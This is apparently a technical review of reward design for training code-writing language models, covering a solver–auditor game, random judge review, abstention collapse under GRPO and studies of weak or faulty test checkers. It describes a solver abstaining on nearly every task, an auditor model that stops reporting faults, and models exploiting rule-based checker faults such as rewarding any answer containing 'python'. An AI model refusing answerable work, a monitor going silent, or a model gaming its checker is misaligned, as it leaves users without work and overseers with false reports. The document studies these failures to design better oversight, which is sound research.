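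A designer who measured the results after the first step would conclude that the harsher penalty had worked. But the two models may never settle into stable behavior. In Rauhut and Junker's simulations without randomness, crime and inspection rates kept swinging widely, and only their averages matched the equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues cite mathematical results showing that some common learning rules can cycle in such games, and that an important family of them can't reliably settle at a mixed equilibrium.

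They therefore judge a reward profile by how the models behave after training with it. They also propose changing the rewards during training to keep the solver mostly correct and the auditor mostly silent. No fixed profile in this game makes that state stable. In one of their language-model runs with fixed rewards, the auditor almost stopped reporting faults. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) studies an earlier economic model with a similar structure, in which a single inspector who plans ahead faces a population of would-be offenders who don't.

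### Reviewing programs at random

If an auditor stops looking for silent failures and the designer checks only the programs that the auditor reports, the failures also disappear from the records. Agarwal and colleagues propose a protocol that adds a judge, a slower and more expensive check such as a human reviewer. They didn't try the protocol in their language-model experiments, where tests could check every program.

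1. The solver submits a program or abstains. Abstentions don't go to the judge.
2. The auditor reads the program and either reports a fault or stays silent.
3. The judge reviews every reported program. It also reviews each unreported one with a fixed probability ρ, such as 10%.
4. The solver and the auditor receive rewards based on the report and the judge's verdict.

The random draw happens after the program and the auditor's decision are final, and neither model has access to it. Otherwise, the models could learn to behave well only when a review was coming.

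If the judge finds a fault that the auditor missed, both models can receive a penalty, so the auditor now risks a loss by staying silent. Suppose we add a penalty of 5 for an exposed miss to the auditor's payoffs from the example, with ρ = 10% and an accurate judge. If a program has a probability *w* of being wrong, reporting it earns 2*w* − 1.1 on average, while staying silent loses 0.5*w*. Reporting is therefore the better choice when *w* is above 44%, compared with 55% without random review.

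Agarwal and colleagues compare this with a 2012 result by the economist David Rahman, who showed that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest. In programming, a designer could submit programs with planted bugs, like those used to train CriticGPT.

### Correcting for what the judge sees

The judge reviews every reported program but only some of the others, so its cases aren't a fair sample. Suppose the solver submits 1,000 programs. The auditor reports 100, of which 80 are wrong, and misses 50 wrong programs among the other 900. If the judge reviews 10% of the unreported programs, it would typically see 90 of them, including 5 of the 50 misses.

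| | Wrong | Correct | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported, all judged | 80 | 20 | 1 |
| Unreported, judged at random | 5 | 85 | 10 |

Of the 190 judged programs, 85 (45%) are wrong. But each randomly reviewed program represents ten unreported ones, so it should count ten times. The weighted number of wrong programs is 80 + 5 × 10 = 130, which gives the true rate of 13%.

The same weights correct the estimate of the designer's average value:

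estimate = (1/*n*) × sum of (value of each judged outcome / its chance of being judged)

Here *n* is the number of submitted programs, including those that the judge never sees. With the designer's values from the first table, the estimate is 0.83, while a plain average over the judged programs would give 0.60. Programs that the judge hasn't seen should never enter the training data as confirmed correct.

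The estimate is right on average, but a low review rate makes it unreliable. At 10%, it would typically be off by about 21 from the true 50 misses. At 1%, the judge would find none of the 50 misses about 60% of the time, and each one it did find would add 100 to the estimate.

### When random review still fails

Random review guarantees that every wrong program has some chance of reaching the judge, but this may not be enough to deter the solver. Let *j* be the chance that a wrong program reaches the judge and *d* the chance that the judge then rejects it. Let *j*′ and *d*′ be the same chances for a correct program. If the solver can reliably control whether its program is correct, its margin is

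(*R* − *L*)(*jd* − *j*′*d*′) − *T*

The solver's mistakes weaken the incentive. If 10% of its programs turn out the opposite of what it intended, the first term shrinks by 20%.

Suppose the auditor never reports anything, the random review rate is 10% and the judge is always right. With the original penalty, the solver's margin is 2 × 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the solver still gains by submitting wrong programs. Lowering *L* below −4 would make the margin positive. A harsher penalty works here because the review rate doesn't fall as the solver improves, much as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's argument would suggest.

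But a harsher penalty can also favor wrong programs over correct ones. Suppose the judge rejects 80% of the wrong programs it sees and 20% of the correct ones, and the auditor reports half of the correct programs and none of the wrong ones. If the judge also reviews a random 10% of the unreported programs, a wrong program has an 8% chance of rejection (0.1 × 0.8) and a correct one has an 11% chance (0.55 × 0.2). The solver's expected penalty is then higher for a correct program, and a harsher penalty widens the difference. The judge may also be less accurate on the programs that reach it than on programs in general, and all these rates can change as the models train.

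The weighted estimate can't correct the judge's mistakes either, because it measures value according to the judge's verdicts. If the judge runs only the base tests, it will accept the flawed lantern program every time, and training will discourage the auditor from reporting the bug.

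## An experiment with changing rewards for solver and auditor

In the small game, no fixed reward profile keeps the solver mostly correct and the auditor mostly silent. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained two language models while a separate program, the controller, kept changing the rewards. The share of wrong programs fell by more than half, mostly because the solver learned to decline tasks it would have failed.

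### One program and one test

The solver and the auditor both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that can already write code and follow instructions. The solver reads a task and either writes a Python program or abstains. If it writes a program, the auditor reads both the task and the program, then either abstains or writes a single `assert` statement. This is a line of Python that raises an error if a condition is false. For the flawed lantern program, a good one would be

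`assert candidate(10, [8, 9]) == 8`

Here `candidate` stands for the solver's program. The flawed program returns 1, so the assert fails, which counts as reporting a fault.

The base tests determine whether a program is treated as correct, so an auditor's report of a bug they missed would still count as a false alarm. Every reward profile lists a separate penalty for a "bug-revealing" assert against a passing program, but sets it to zero. So at best, the auditor gains nothing by finding such a bug.

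The training set had 3,609 tasks. About nine in ten came from APPS, a collection of programming problems, and the rest came from MBPP and HumanEval+. The researchers kept another 200 tasks from the same sources for validation.

### Taking turns

The main run had 80 rounds, each with four steps:

1. The controller picks one of eight reward profiles.
2. The solver trains for 75 GRPO steps under that profile while the auditor stays fixed. It writes eight responses to each task.
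3. The updated solver writes new programs, and the auditor trains on them for 75 steps while the solver stays fixed. It writes eight responses to each program.
4. Both models work on held-out tasks, and the controller records the average value to the designer.

The controller has to try every profile often enough to judge it while favouring those that seem to work. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random score for each profile and picks the profile with the highest score. The scores come from a bell curve centred on the profile's average value so far, with a standard deviation of

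σ / √(*N* + 1)

Here *N* is the number of times the controller has used the profile, and σ sets the overall randomness. A profile with few trials has a wide curve, so it can still get a high score. Old results become less relevant as the models change, so the controller reduces their weight by 10% each round. In a toy version of the game with two tiny neural networks, Thompson sampling reached similar values to other selection rules, but sooner.

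The researchers compared this run with three others that used the same total number of GRPO steps. One used the default profile throughout. Another used a binary profile throughout, in which every reward is 0 or 1. The third trained only the solver, for 150 steps per round, and gave it a reward of 1 for passing the base tests and 0 for anything else.

### When attempting a task pays

Let *p* be the solver's chance of writing a correct program, *b* its reward for abstaining and *e* its average reward for a wrong program. A correct program earns 1, so attempting the task pays more than abstaining when

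*p* > (*b* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

The value of *e* depends on how often the auditor catches wrong programs. The default profile gives the solver a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, 0.1 for an uncaught wrong program and −1 for a caught one. If the auditor never catches a wrong program, submitting one brings the same reward as abstaining, so any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile.

If an uncaught wrong program instead receives a reward of −0.55, an attempt is worthwhile only when *p* − 0.55(1 − *p*) is more than 0.1, so *p* must exceed 42%. The table gives the thresholds for all eight profiles.

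| Profile | Abstain | Wrong, uncaught | Wrong, caught | Threshold with no catches | Threshold if half are caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | Always pays | 38% |
| Medium abstention | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1 | 11% | 45% |
| High abstention | 0.55 | 0.1 | −1 | 50% | 69% |
| Strict on caught errors | 0.1 | −0.2 | −1.8 | 25% | 55% |
| Lenient on caught errors | 0.1 | 0.35 | −0.4 | Always pays | 12% |
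| Silent-failure penalty | 0.1 | −0.55 | −1 | 42% | 49% |
| Audit-seeking | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | Always pays | 38% |
| False-alarm-averse | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | Always pays | 38% |

The last two profiles change only the auditor's rewards. By default, the auditor earns 1 for a catch and loses 1 for a false alarm. It loses 0.15 if its assert misses a wrong program and 2 if its output is invalid. If it abstains, it earns 0.05 when the program is correct and nothing when the program is wrong.

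The silent-failure profile also changes the auditor's rewards, and may not have the intended effect. The auditor loses 0.35 for abstaining on a wrong program but 1.25 for writing an assert that misses the bug. On a wrong program, writing an assert therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the assert has at least a 40% chance of exposing the bug, compared with 13% under the default profile.

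### Fewer wrong programs, mostly from fewer attempts

Agarwal and colleagues measured the share of all responses that were wrong programs, whether or not the auditor caught them. At the first checkpoint of the main run, the share on the validation tasks was 61.9%. The final figures were:

| Training | Wrong programs |
|---|---|
| Changing profiles | 28.6% |
| Fixed default profile | 59.8% |
| Fixed binary profile | 60.8% |
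| Solver only | 62.2% |

The result for changing profiles is 52% lower than the best of the others. Co-author Elad Hazan reports a reduction of about 32% on validation tasks in his post *alignment as equilibrium design*, but in the paper's current version that figure comes from a different benchmark, LiveCodeBench.

To see whether the solver was declining the right tasks, the researchers made it answer every task. It failed 86% of the tasks it would have declined, compared with 58% of all tasks, so its abstentions were selective.

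Better programs explain only a small part of the 33-point drop. When forced to answer every task in the same test, the trained solver still failed 58% of the time, only about 4 points below the 61.9% of programs that were wrong at the start. This comparison is approximate because the starting figure leaves out abstentions and answers cut off by the length limit.

Based on these figures, the solver declined about a third of the validation tasks. Per 100 tasks, it gave up about 5 correct programs and avoided about 29 wrong ones. This is a good trade for a user who would otherwise have received the wrong programs without warning, but the solver didn't become much better at programming.

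### The auditor that stopped reporting

Under the fixed default profile, the auditor had come to abstain 99.7% of the time when the researchers checked the run after round 46, and the average value to the designer was −0.17. The solver risked little by writing wrong programs, since this profile rewards an uncaught one as much as an abstention.

The paper defines silent failures in two ways, which give very different rates in a collapse like this one. The main definition counts every wrong program that the auditor doesn't catch. The charts of behaviour during training count only those for which the auditor wrote an assert that missed the bug, and show abstentions separately. Suppose 600 of 1,000 programs are wrong and the auditor abstains on 99.7% of the wrong ones. The silent failure rate is then at least 59.8% by the main definition but at most about 0.2% in the training charts, where the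 auditor would appear to miss almost nothing.

Agarwal and colleagues see the collapse as an example of the paradox from their game. In their account, the solver improved, correct programs became common and auditing stopped being worthwhile. The validation results fit this account poorly, because 59.8% of the solver's responses were still wrong programs at the end of the run.

The penalty for invalid output could also explain the collapse. Suppose 60% of programs are wrong, and the auditor's asserts catch half of them and raise false alarms on 40% of the correct ones. The average reward would then be 0.095 for writing an assert and 0.02 for abstaining. But each invalid assert carries a penalty of 2, so abstaining would have a higher average reward if more than about 4% of asserts were invalid. The auditor trained with the binary profile, which has no penalties and never rewards abstaining,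 kept writing asserts. This is consistent with the penalties causing the collapse, but the two profiles also differ in other ways.

### The solver that stopped answering

In a further run, the researchers trained the solver alone and rewarded it with 1 for a correct program, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong program. By the end of training, 97.5% of its validation responses were abstentions, 1.5% were correct programs and 1% were wrong programs. On LiveCodeBench, it abstained on all 400 tasks.

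The rewards alone don't explain why the solver abstained. Attempting a task has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of success is above 10%, and a similar solver succeeds on about 40% of the validation tasks. Attempting every task would have earned about four times as much reward as abstaining.

GRPO may be responsible, because it rescales the rewards within each group. If the solver can't solve a task, and four of its eight responses are abstentions and four are wrong programs, the rewards are 0.1 and 0, with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The abstentions get an advantage of +1 and the wrong programs −1, the same as if the reward for abstaining were 100. On an easy task where all eight programs pass, every advantage is zero, so nothing offsets the push towards abstaining.

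Once abstention is common, a typical group might contain seven abstentions and one attempt. The attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, so training favours attempts only when they succeed more than 50% of the time. GRPO has in effect raised this threshold from 10%. The solver's average success rate is below 50%, and because it uses the same weights for all tasks, learning to abstain on hard ones can make it abstain on easy ones too.

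*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives this rescaling effect for a model that earns 1 for a correct answer, loses λ for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. Answering should have a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% for a penalty of 4.5. When answers are rare, every penalty has the same effect under GRPO as a penalty of 1, so the threshold becomes 50%.

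They also prove that, without this rescaling, a model can drift towards refusing everything if answering every question would lose reward on average and the decisions to answer depend on shared weights. For a model that answers with probability *P*, each update to that choice is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*). Updates are about 25 times smaller at *P* = 1% than at 50%, so the model recovers very slowly. Many training methods add a "KL penalty" for moving away from the original model, but its effect on these updates shrinks by the same factor. Agarwal and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, and this result suggests that adding one might not have prevented the collapse.

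The average training reward can hide the problem. As a model stops giving answers that lose reward, its average rises towards zero and training appears to be working. In Che and colleagues' experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped, within ten training steps, answering questions that it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually began to recover.

Their remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and state its confidence, and to reward both correct answers and accurate confidence. The user then discards answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. In their experiments, the model answered more questions, was more accurate and gave better confidence estimates. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search for information, keeps abstention as a choice but lowers its reward when a model refuses more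 often than expected. That method addresses "lazy refusal", in which a model refuses because it is easier than carrying out a long search.

Rewarding abstention doesn't always cause a collapse. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss in performance, particularly in larger models.

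### Did the controller's choices matter?

The run with changing profiles avoided both collapses, and its average value to the designer became positive and stayed positive. That value stayed near zero with the binary profile and negative with the default profile. Agarwal and colleagues credit the controller with finding rewards that worked better.

But the controller chose among the profiles almost at random. Over 80 rounds it used each of them between 8 and 11 times, close to the 10 expected from an even split. Its final estimates of their values ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, and the random part of the scores was much larger than that difference. Even with the lower of the paper's two values for σ, 0.55, a profile used in every round would have a standard deviation of about 0.17.

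Switching between profiles may have helped regardless of which ones the controller chose. The mixture may also have worked because some profiles gave the solver a reason to abstain. Over the 80 rounds, the average reward was about 0.17 for abstaining and 0.02 for an uncaught wrong program. If the auditor caught nothing, attempting a problem was therefore better than abstaining only when the solver's chance of success was above about 16%. None of the three main comparison runs gave the solver a reason to abstain once the auditor stopped catching wrong programs. A run that picked profiles at random and another that held rewards fixed at these averages would help separate the two explanations.

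A reader of *alignment as equilibrium design* questioned whether the fixed default profile was a strong comparison, since the controller had estimated that profile's value while also using others. Hazan replied that the comparisons included the profile the controller chose most often. The paper's counts don't support this, because the controller used the default in only 9 rounds and used all but one of the other profiles more often. The reader also suggested fixing the rewards once the solver was performing well, then continuing to train to see whether the solver got worse. That would directly test whether the changing rewards were keeping the two models in a good state.

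The researchers also varied how often the controller chose a profile while keeping the total training about the same. In a single run of each schedule, the final models did better with 40 longer rounds than with 80, and worse with 160 shorter ones. The researchers suggest that short rounds give the models too little time to adapt before the rewards change.

### Which model improved the result

The researchers saved the solver and the auditor at eight points in the main run and tested each saved solver with each saved auditor. The table gives the average value to the designer for some of these pairs.

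| | First auditor | Auditor from round 22 | Final auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First solver** | −0.053 | 0.078 | 0.085 |
| **Final solver** | 0.176 | 0.286 | 0.213 |

Replacing the first solver with the final one, while keeping the first auditor, raised the value by 0.229. Replacing the auditor as well added only 0.037. The best pair used an auditor from early in training, so the later rounds may not have improved the auditor. Small differences in the table may be noise, since each pair gave only two responses to each of the 200 tasks.

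A smaller auditor also worked. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter auditor with the 7-billion-parameter solver, the pair reached a value of 0.17. This is encouraging for auditing with small models, but the other results suggest that most of the value could have come from the solver.

The evidence that the auditor's asserts help repair programs is mixed. The researchers showed each assert to the solver and let it revise its program. Revision fixed 15 programs and broke 4 with the models trained on the binary profile, but fixed 10 and broke 13 with those trained on changing profiles.

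### New problems and the designer's values

The researchers then tried the models on 400 LiveCodeBench contest problems not used in training. The solver trained with changing profiles wrote wrong programs for 56.75% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the one trained with the binary profile and 85.25% for the original model. It declined more than a quarter of the tasks and was nearly always right to do so, since it failed on 99% of them when forced to answer. When forced to answer every task, it failed on 85%, so it was no better at solving these problems than the original model.

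Yet it was worth less to the designer than the original model, the binary-trained pair or the solver trained alone. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to too much abstention on unfamiliar problems. But the solver would have failed almost every task it declined, so abstaining can have lowered the score only because the designer values an abstention less than a wrong program that the auditor is very likely to catch. A weaker auditor could also have lowered the score.

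A designer who valued abstention above a caught error might rank the systems differently. The researchers acknowledge that the values may need adjusting for new kinds of tasks. The share of wrong programs doesn't depend on these values, so it is a safer basis for comparing the systems.

All the main comparisons use one training run per method. The paper's confidence intervals account for variation in which tasks were tested, but not for variation between training runs. The new method also needs more compute than training a solver alone for the same number of GRPO steps, because the system has to generate and run the auditor's asserts.

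The tests can accept wrong programs, so the true share of wrong programs could be higher than 28.6% on the validation tasks and 56.75% on LiveCodeBench. The solver also gets the full reward of 1 when a wrong program passes, and no change to the other rewards in the profile would discourage this.

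## What training on a weak test suite does to a model

A weak test suite makes the same mistake every time, so the flawed lantern program always earns the full reward. A checker that made mistakes at random would reward it only some of the time.

Suppose random errors reverse 15% of all rewards, and a wrong program and a correct one each appear 100 times. The wrong one earns a reward about 15 times and the correct one about 85 times, so training still favours the correct one. If there are no random errors but the wrong program is a false pass, both earn a reward all 100 times, and training does not favour the correct one.

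The problem is worst when the model writes no correct program at all. Say it writes eight programs for the lantern task. Two pass the base tests, but both ignore the left end of the street. GRPO assigns the same advantages as in the earlier example of eight programs:

| Programs | Correct? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that ignore only the left end | No | 1 | about +1.73 |
| Six with mistakes that the tests catch | No | 0 | about −0.58 |

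In Zhang's training runs, every accepted program was a false pass in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, depending on the model.

This update may do little harm on the lantern task, because the six programs it discourages are also wrong. The more important question is whether many such updates make the model worse at programming in general.

### Identical training with two test suites

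Zhang (July 2026) trained pairs of models that differed only in the tests that determined their rewards. One model in each pair earned a reward for passing MBPP's original tests (about 3 per task), and the other for passing the extra tests from MBPP+ (about 105 per task). Both started from the same model and trained on the same 250 tasks for 400 GRPO steps, with groups of eight programs.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters and five runs per test suite. Zhang then repeated it with DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) and Llama-3.2 (1 billion), and tested all the trained models on 292 held-out tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, using only the extra tests.

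Before training, Zhang measured each task's leakiness, which is the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the extra ones. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs per task and ran both test suites on each program. If 10 programs pass the original tests and 4 of them fail the extra tests, the leakiness is 40%. If no program passes the original tests, the leakiness is undefined. Over all tasks, 15.3% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones.

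Zhang preregistered some of the analyses, which means fixing the question and the method before the data existed. This prevents a researcher from choosing the analysis with the most striking result. The other analyses are exploratory and deserve less confidence. The table gives the main results, which are for Qwen unless noted otherwise.

| Question | Result | Preregistered? |
|---|---|---|
| How much better did models trained on the extra tests do on held-out tasks? | 0.20 points | Yes |
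| How well did leakiness predict false passes during training? | Correlation of 0.80 | Yes |
| Did false passes become more common over 800 steps? (DeepSeek and Llama) | No increase detected | Yes |
| How much more reward did the original tests give in training? | 8.37 points | No |
| How many of the rewarded false passes were really wrong? | 47.57% | No |
| Did the untrained models already make the same mistakes? (all three models) | Yes, in 9 of 11 cases | No |

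### More reward, but little difference in ability

The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training but did no better on held-out tasks. A developer who looked only at the training reward would have overestimated these models.

They didn't do much worse either. Zhang decided in advance to count a loss of less than 1.5 points on held-out tasks as small. The measured loss was 0.20 points, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75. The bound was also below 1.5 points for the other two model families on all held-out tasks combined, but Llama's results on the MBPP tasks alone were too uncertain to meet that standard.

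However, the training had only a modest effect. With either suite, Qwen improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+. The experiment rules out a large loss, but it doesn't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of that improvement and enough to matter.

An average can also hide harm on particular kinds of task. On the 47 held-out tasks that Zhang's audit marked as leaky, Qwen did 1.60 points worse after training on the original tests, while on the other 81 held-out MBPP tasks there was almost no difference. But this comparison was exploratory, and five tasks accounted for 60% of the gap. For DeepSeek the difference went the other way, and Llama's result was inconclusive.

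### Predicting where false passes will appear

A task's leakiness before training predicted well what share of its rewarded programs would be false passes during training. Zhang ranked the tasks on both measures and found a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. After accounting for task difficulty, the correlation was 0.79. For DeepSeek and Llama, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.70.

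On the 77 training tasks marked as leaky, 45.9% of Qwen's rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the other 173 tasks. Both results were preregistered.

Part of the correlation is expected, because both measures compare the same two test suites on programs from nearly the same model. But it would have been lower if training had shifted the false passes to new tasks, so the correlation suggests that they still occurred mostly on the same tasks after training.

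The audit needs only one round of sampling from the untrained model. Because 18 of the 250 tasks accounted for about half of all the false passes, a developer could begin by repairing the tests for those 18.

A leakiness of zero can be weak evidence that a task's tests are sound, because it may be based on very few programs. If only four of the 16 programs pass the original tests and all four also pass the extra ones, the true leakiness could still be as high as 60%. Programs written during training later falsely passed the tests on 74 tasks that the audit had marked as clean.

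### Were the rewarded programs really wrong?

A program that passes the original tests and fails the extra ones may still be correct, because the extra tests have faults of their own. Zhang first tried to check small samples of the false passes by hand. In one sample of 24, eight verdicts depended on quirks of the tests, and in a second sample of 20 programs labelled as wrong, six labels had to be overturned.

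Zhang then audited all 2,821 false passes that had earned Qwen a reward, using written rules for each task. The audit confirmed that 1,342 of them, or 47.57%, were wrong. Most of the remainder fell into four groups:

- **Faulty expected outputs:** One task asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution has a bug, so the extra tests expect 0 for "Aaa" when the right answer is 1. Of the 102 extra tests for this task, 48 reject correct programs.
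- **Illegal inputs:** Another task takes a whole number, but three of its tests supply decimals such as 1000000.0. Programs written for whole numbers crash on them.
- **Unstated rules:** One task asks the program to remove names that begin with a lowercase letter. The reference solution also removes names with a capital letter after the first position, which the description never mentions.
- **Time limits:** Some programs were correct but too slow for the larger inputs.

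The share confirmed as wrong fell from 68.84% to 59.91%, then to 47.57%, as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. The 95% interval for the last figure is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the false passes come from a limited number of tasks. The share rises to 81% if each task counts equally, so a few tasks with faulty extra tests and many false passes lower the main figure.

The other two models had similar or higher shares, 45.37% for DeepSeek and 62.78% for Llama. Llama's figure had the least thorough audit, and some of the model's failures were syntax errors.

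False passes made up about 15% of Qwen's rewarded programs. About half of these were programs that the original tests may have been right to accept, so confirmed wrong programs made up about 7%. The true figure could be higher, since even 105 tests can miss a bug. Still, the fault is milder than the 8.37-point difference in reward suggests.

### Errors the models already made

A model could produce false passes because training taught it mistakes that the tests miss, or because it made those mistakes before training and the tests did not discourage them. Zhang's evidence, most of it exploratory, favours the second explanation.

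For 11 tasks that kept producing false passes, Zhang identified the typical wrong output and looked for it in new programs by the untrained models. For 9 of the 11 tasks, this output was at least as common among the untrained models' false passes as among the trained models'. Other ways of averaging across the three models gave 7 and 10 tasks.

The models' wrong programs also varied. On the task with the most persistent false passes, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so training rewarded the same mistake in different code. A search for signs of cheating, such as code that interferes with the tests, found none.

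If training taught the models to exploit the weak tests, false passes should become more common over time. In Qwen's runs, false passes made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from noise. DeepSeek's share fell slightly.

Four hundred steps might be too few for a trend to appear, so Zhang preregistered new runs of 800 steps with DeepSeek and Llama, three for each test suite. The main measure was the share of groups, among those with any accepted programs, in which every accepted program was a false pass. This share didn't rise in either model. The DeepSeek runs had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 3.4 points over the 800 steps, so they are fairly strong evidence against a rise that large. The Llama runs would probably have missed a rise of four points.

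Even the longer runs gave the models little practice on each task. Zhang's counts imply that a 400-step run contained about 6,400 programs. With eight programs per group and 250 tasks, each task came up about three times, or six in the longer runs. Even if a false pass earned a reward every time, it had few chances to do so.

### What random errors do

Studies also found that training can still work when the checker makes random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MBPP and reversed some of the rewards at random. They made a new random choice of whether to reverse the reward each time a task came up.

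In the main experiment, an error reversed every reward in a group. In the lantern example, the two accepted programs would then get an advantage of −1.73 and the six others +0.58. If this happened 15% of the time, the average advantage of the accepted programs would be

0.85 × 1.73 − 0.15 × 1.73 = 1.21

This is 70% of the original value and still points in the same direction. The average falls to zero only when half the groups are reversed.

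Other papers cite this work as showing that training tolerates random error rates of up to 15%. The current version reports that the average score was within 1 point of the score from error-free training at error rates up to 20%, and about 2 points lower at 30%. But the results varied between runs, and the interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points.

How the errors are spread also matters. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards of individual programs instead of whole groups, an error rate of 10% lowered Qwen's best score from 0.900 to 0.864, where 1 means passing every test. Reversing a whole group's rewards only reverses the differences between them, whereas individual errors scramble those differences.

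These experiments can't measure the harm from false passes, because Plesner and colleagues used MBPP's original tests as their error-free checker for both training and scoring. Zhang found that those tests accept some wrong programs, and every version of the experiment counts those programs as successes.

Another experiment came closer to a persistent fault. A second model, the judge, read each program the solver wrote and predicted which tests it would pass, and those predictions set the solver's reward. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the solver's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, even as the judge's rewards kept rising. There was only one run per judge, and the smaller judge was less accurate as well as more likely to reward wrong programs, so the difference in scores may not be due only to rewarding wrong programs.

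### The threshold for learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how many random errors training can withstand. Their measure is

*J* = true-pass rate − false-pass rate

The true-pass rate is the share of correct programs that the checker accepts. Under GRPO, the average advantage of correct programs exceeds that of wrong ones by

*J* / standard deviation of the rewards

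If *J* is positive, training makes correct programs more common. If the checker accepts correct and wrong programs at the same rate, *J* is zero and the reward favors neither. If it accepts wrong programs more often than correct ones, *J* is negative and training makes the model worse.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems, with independent random errors. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. After 1,410 steps, the results, averaged over five runs, were:

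| Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | *J* | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change at zero is sharp, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that random errors slow learning without lowering the level the model eventually reaches, as long as *J* is positive and nothing in training holds it near its starting point. The runs don't test that prediction because they ended while the models trained with more errors were still well behind.

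In the two rows with a *J* of 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones, so *J* doesn't fully measure the harm.

MBPP's tests accept most correct programs and reject many wrong ones, so their overall *J* is well above zero. But that average includes false passes, which are wrong programs that the tests accept. *J* is zero between a false pass and a correct program because the tests accept both every time. Training can therefore reduce the mistakes that the tests catch without reducing false passes, which is broadly what Zhang observed.

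### Errors that follow a rule

Persistent errors can do far more damage than this. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used a variant of GRPO to train two models on long sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because they could compute every right answer, they could plant a specific fault in the checker and track its effects exactly. The table shows how often the models answered correctly after training.

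| Fault in the checker | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | OLMo3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random fault did little harm, even though it accepted half of all wrong answers. The faults that followed a rule either left the models performing well below their potential or ruined them.

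The two words had different effects because of what the models wrote along with them. A model that began with "Certainly" usually went on to do the sum properly. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly every answer earned a reward and learning stalled. To include "python", the models wrote something that looked like code and made up its output, so training reinforced a method that rarely gave the right result.

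Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the rewarded behaviour appeared before training and whether it tended to accompany right answers. An error rate measured before training doesn't reveal either. In one comparison, they narrowed a fault in the checker so that it let through only near misses on one side of the right answer. The checker then made fewer errors at the start of training, but the models ended up worse.

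A model also needs a reliable reward to learn an exploit. When the checker accepted answers containing "python" only half the time, the models didn't learn to exploit the fault. This supports the idea that an error does more harm when it happens every time, as a false pass does.

Faults that rejected right answers were less damaging. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. Using an accurate checker on every tenth step prevented most of the harm from "Certainly", but preventing the collapse with "python" required using it on every second step.

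### Why the findings differ

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. The most harmful errors are those that a model can learn to trigger.

| Study | Source of the errors | Same mistake rewarded every time? | Can one habit trigger it on every task? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Random reversals | No | No | Small loss at moderate error rates |
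| Rad and colleagues | Random reversals | No | No | Learning continues if *J* is positive |
| Egashira and colleagues | Planted rules | Yes | Yes | Learning stalls or collapses |
| Zhang | Gaps in a real test suite | Yes | Probably not | Inflated reward, little measured loss |

The word "python" earned a reward on every sum, so the model needed only one habit. The gaps in MBPP's tests differ from task to task. Ignoring the left end of a street earns a reward on the lantern task but doesn't help with a task about balanced brackets. A broader habit, such as skipping unusual inputs, might pass on many tasks, but a program that handles those inputs correctly earns the same reward. Training would favour the habit only where the model can't write the correct program or writes it less often than the flawed one.

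The planted fault most like a weak test suite accepted any answer within 10% of the right one. It rewarded nearly correct work, as MBPP's tests often do, and kept both models well below their potential. But it soon accepted almost everything the models wrote, which left them nothing to learn from. MBPP's original tests, by contrast, still rejected about 40% of Qwen's programs.

Real checkers may not fit either category. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that the errors of one checker for maths answers tended to occur together in the same group, with a correlation of 0.53. By the formula for the effective number of tests, eight answers then carry as much information about those errors as 1.7 independent ones. Gupta and Joshi caution that some of this clustering may reflect the difficulty of the problems.

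### What small models and short runs leave open

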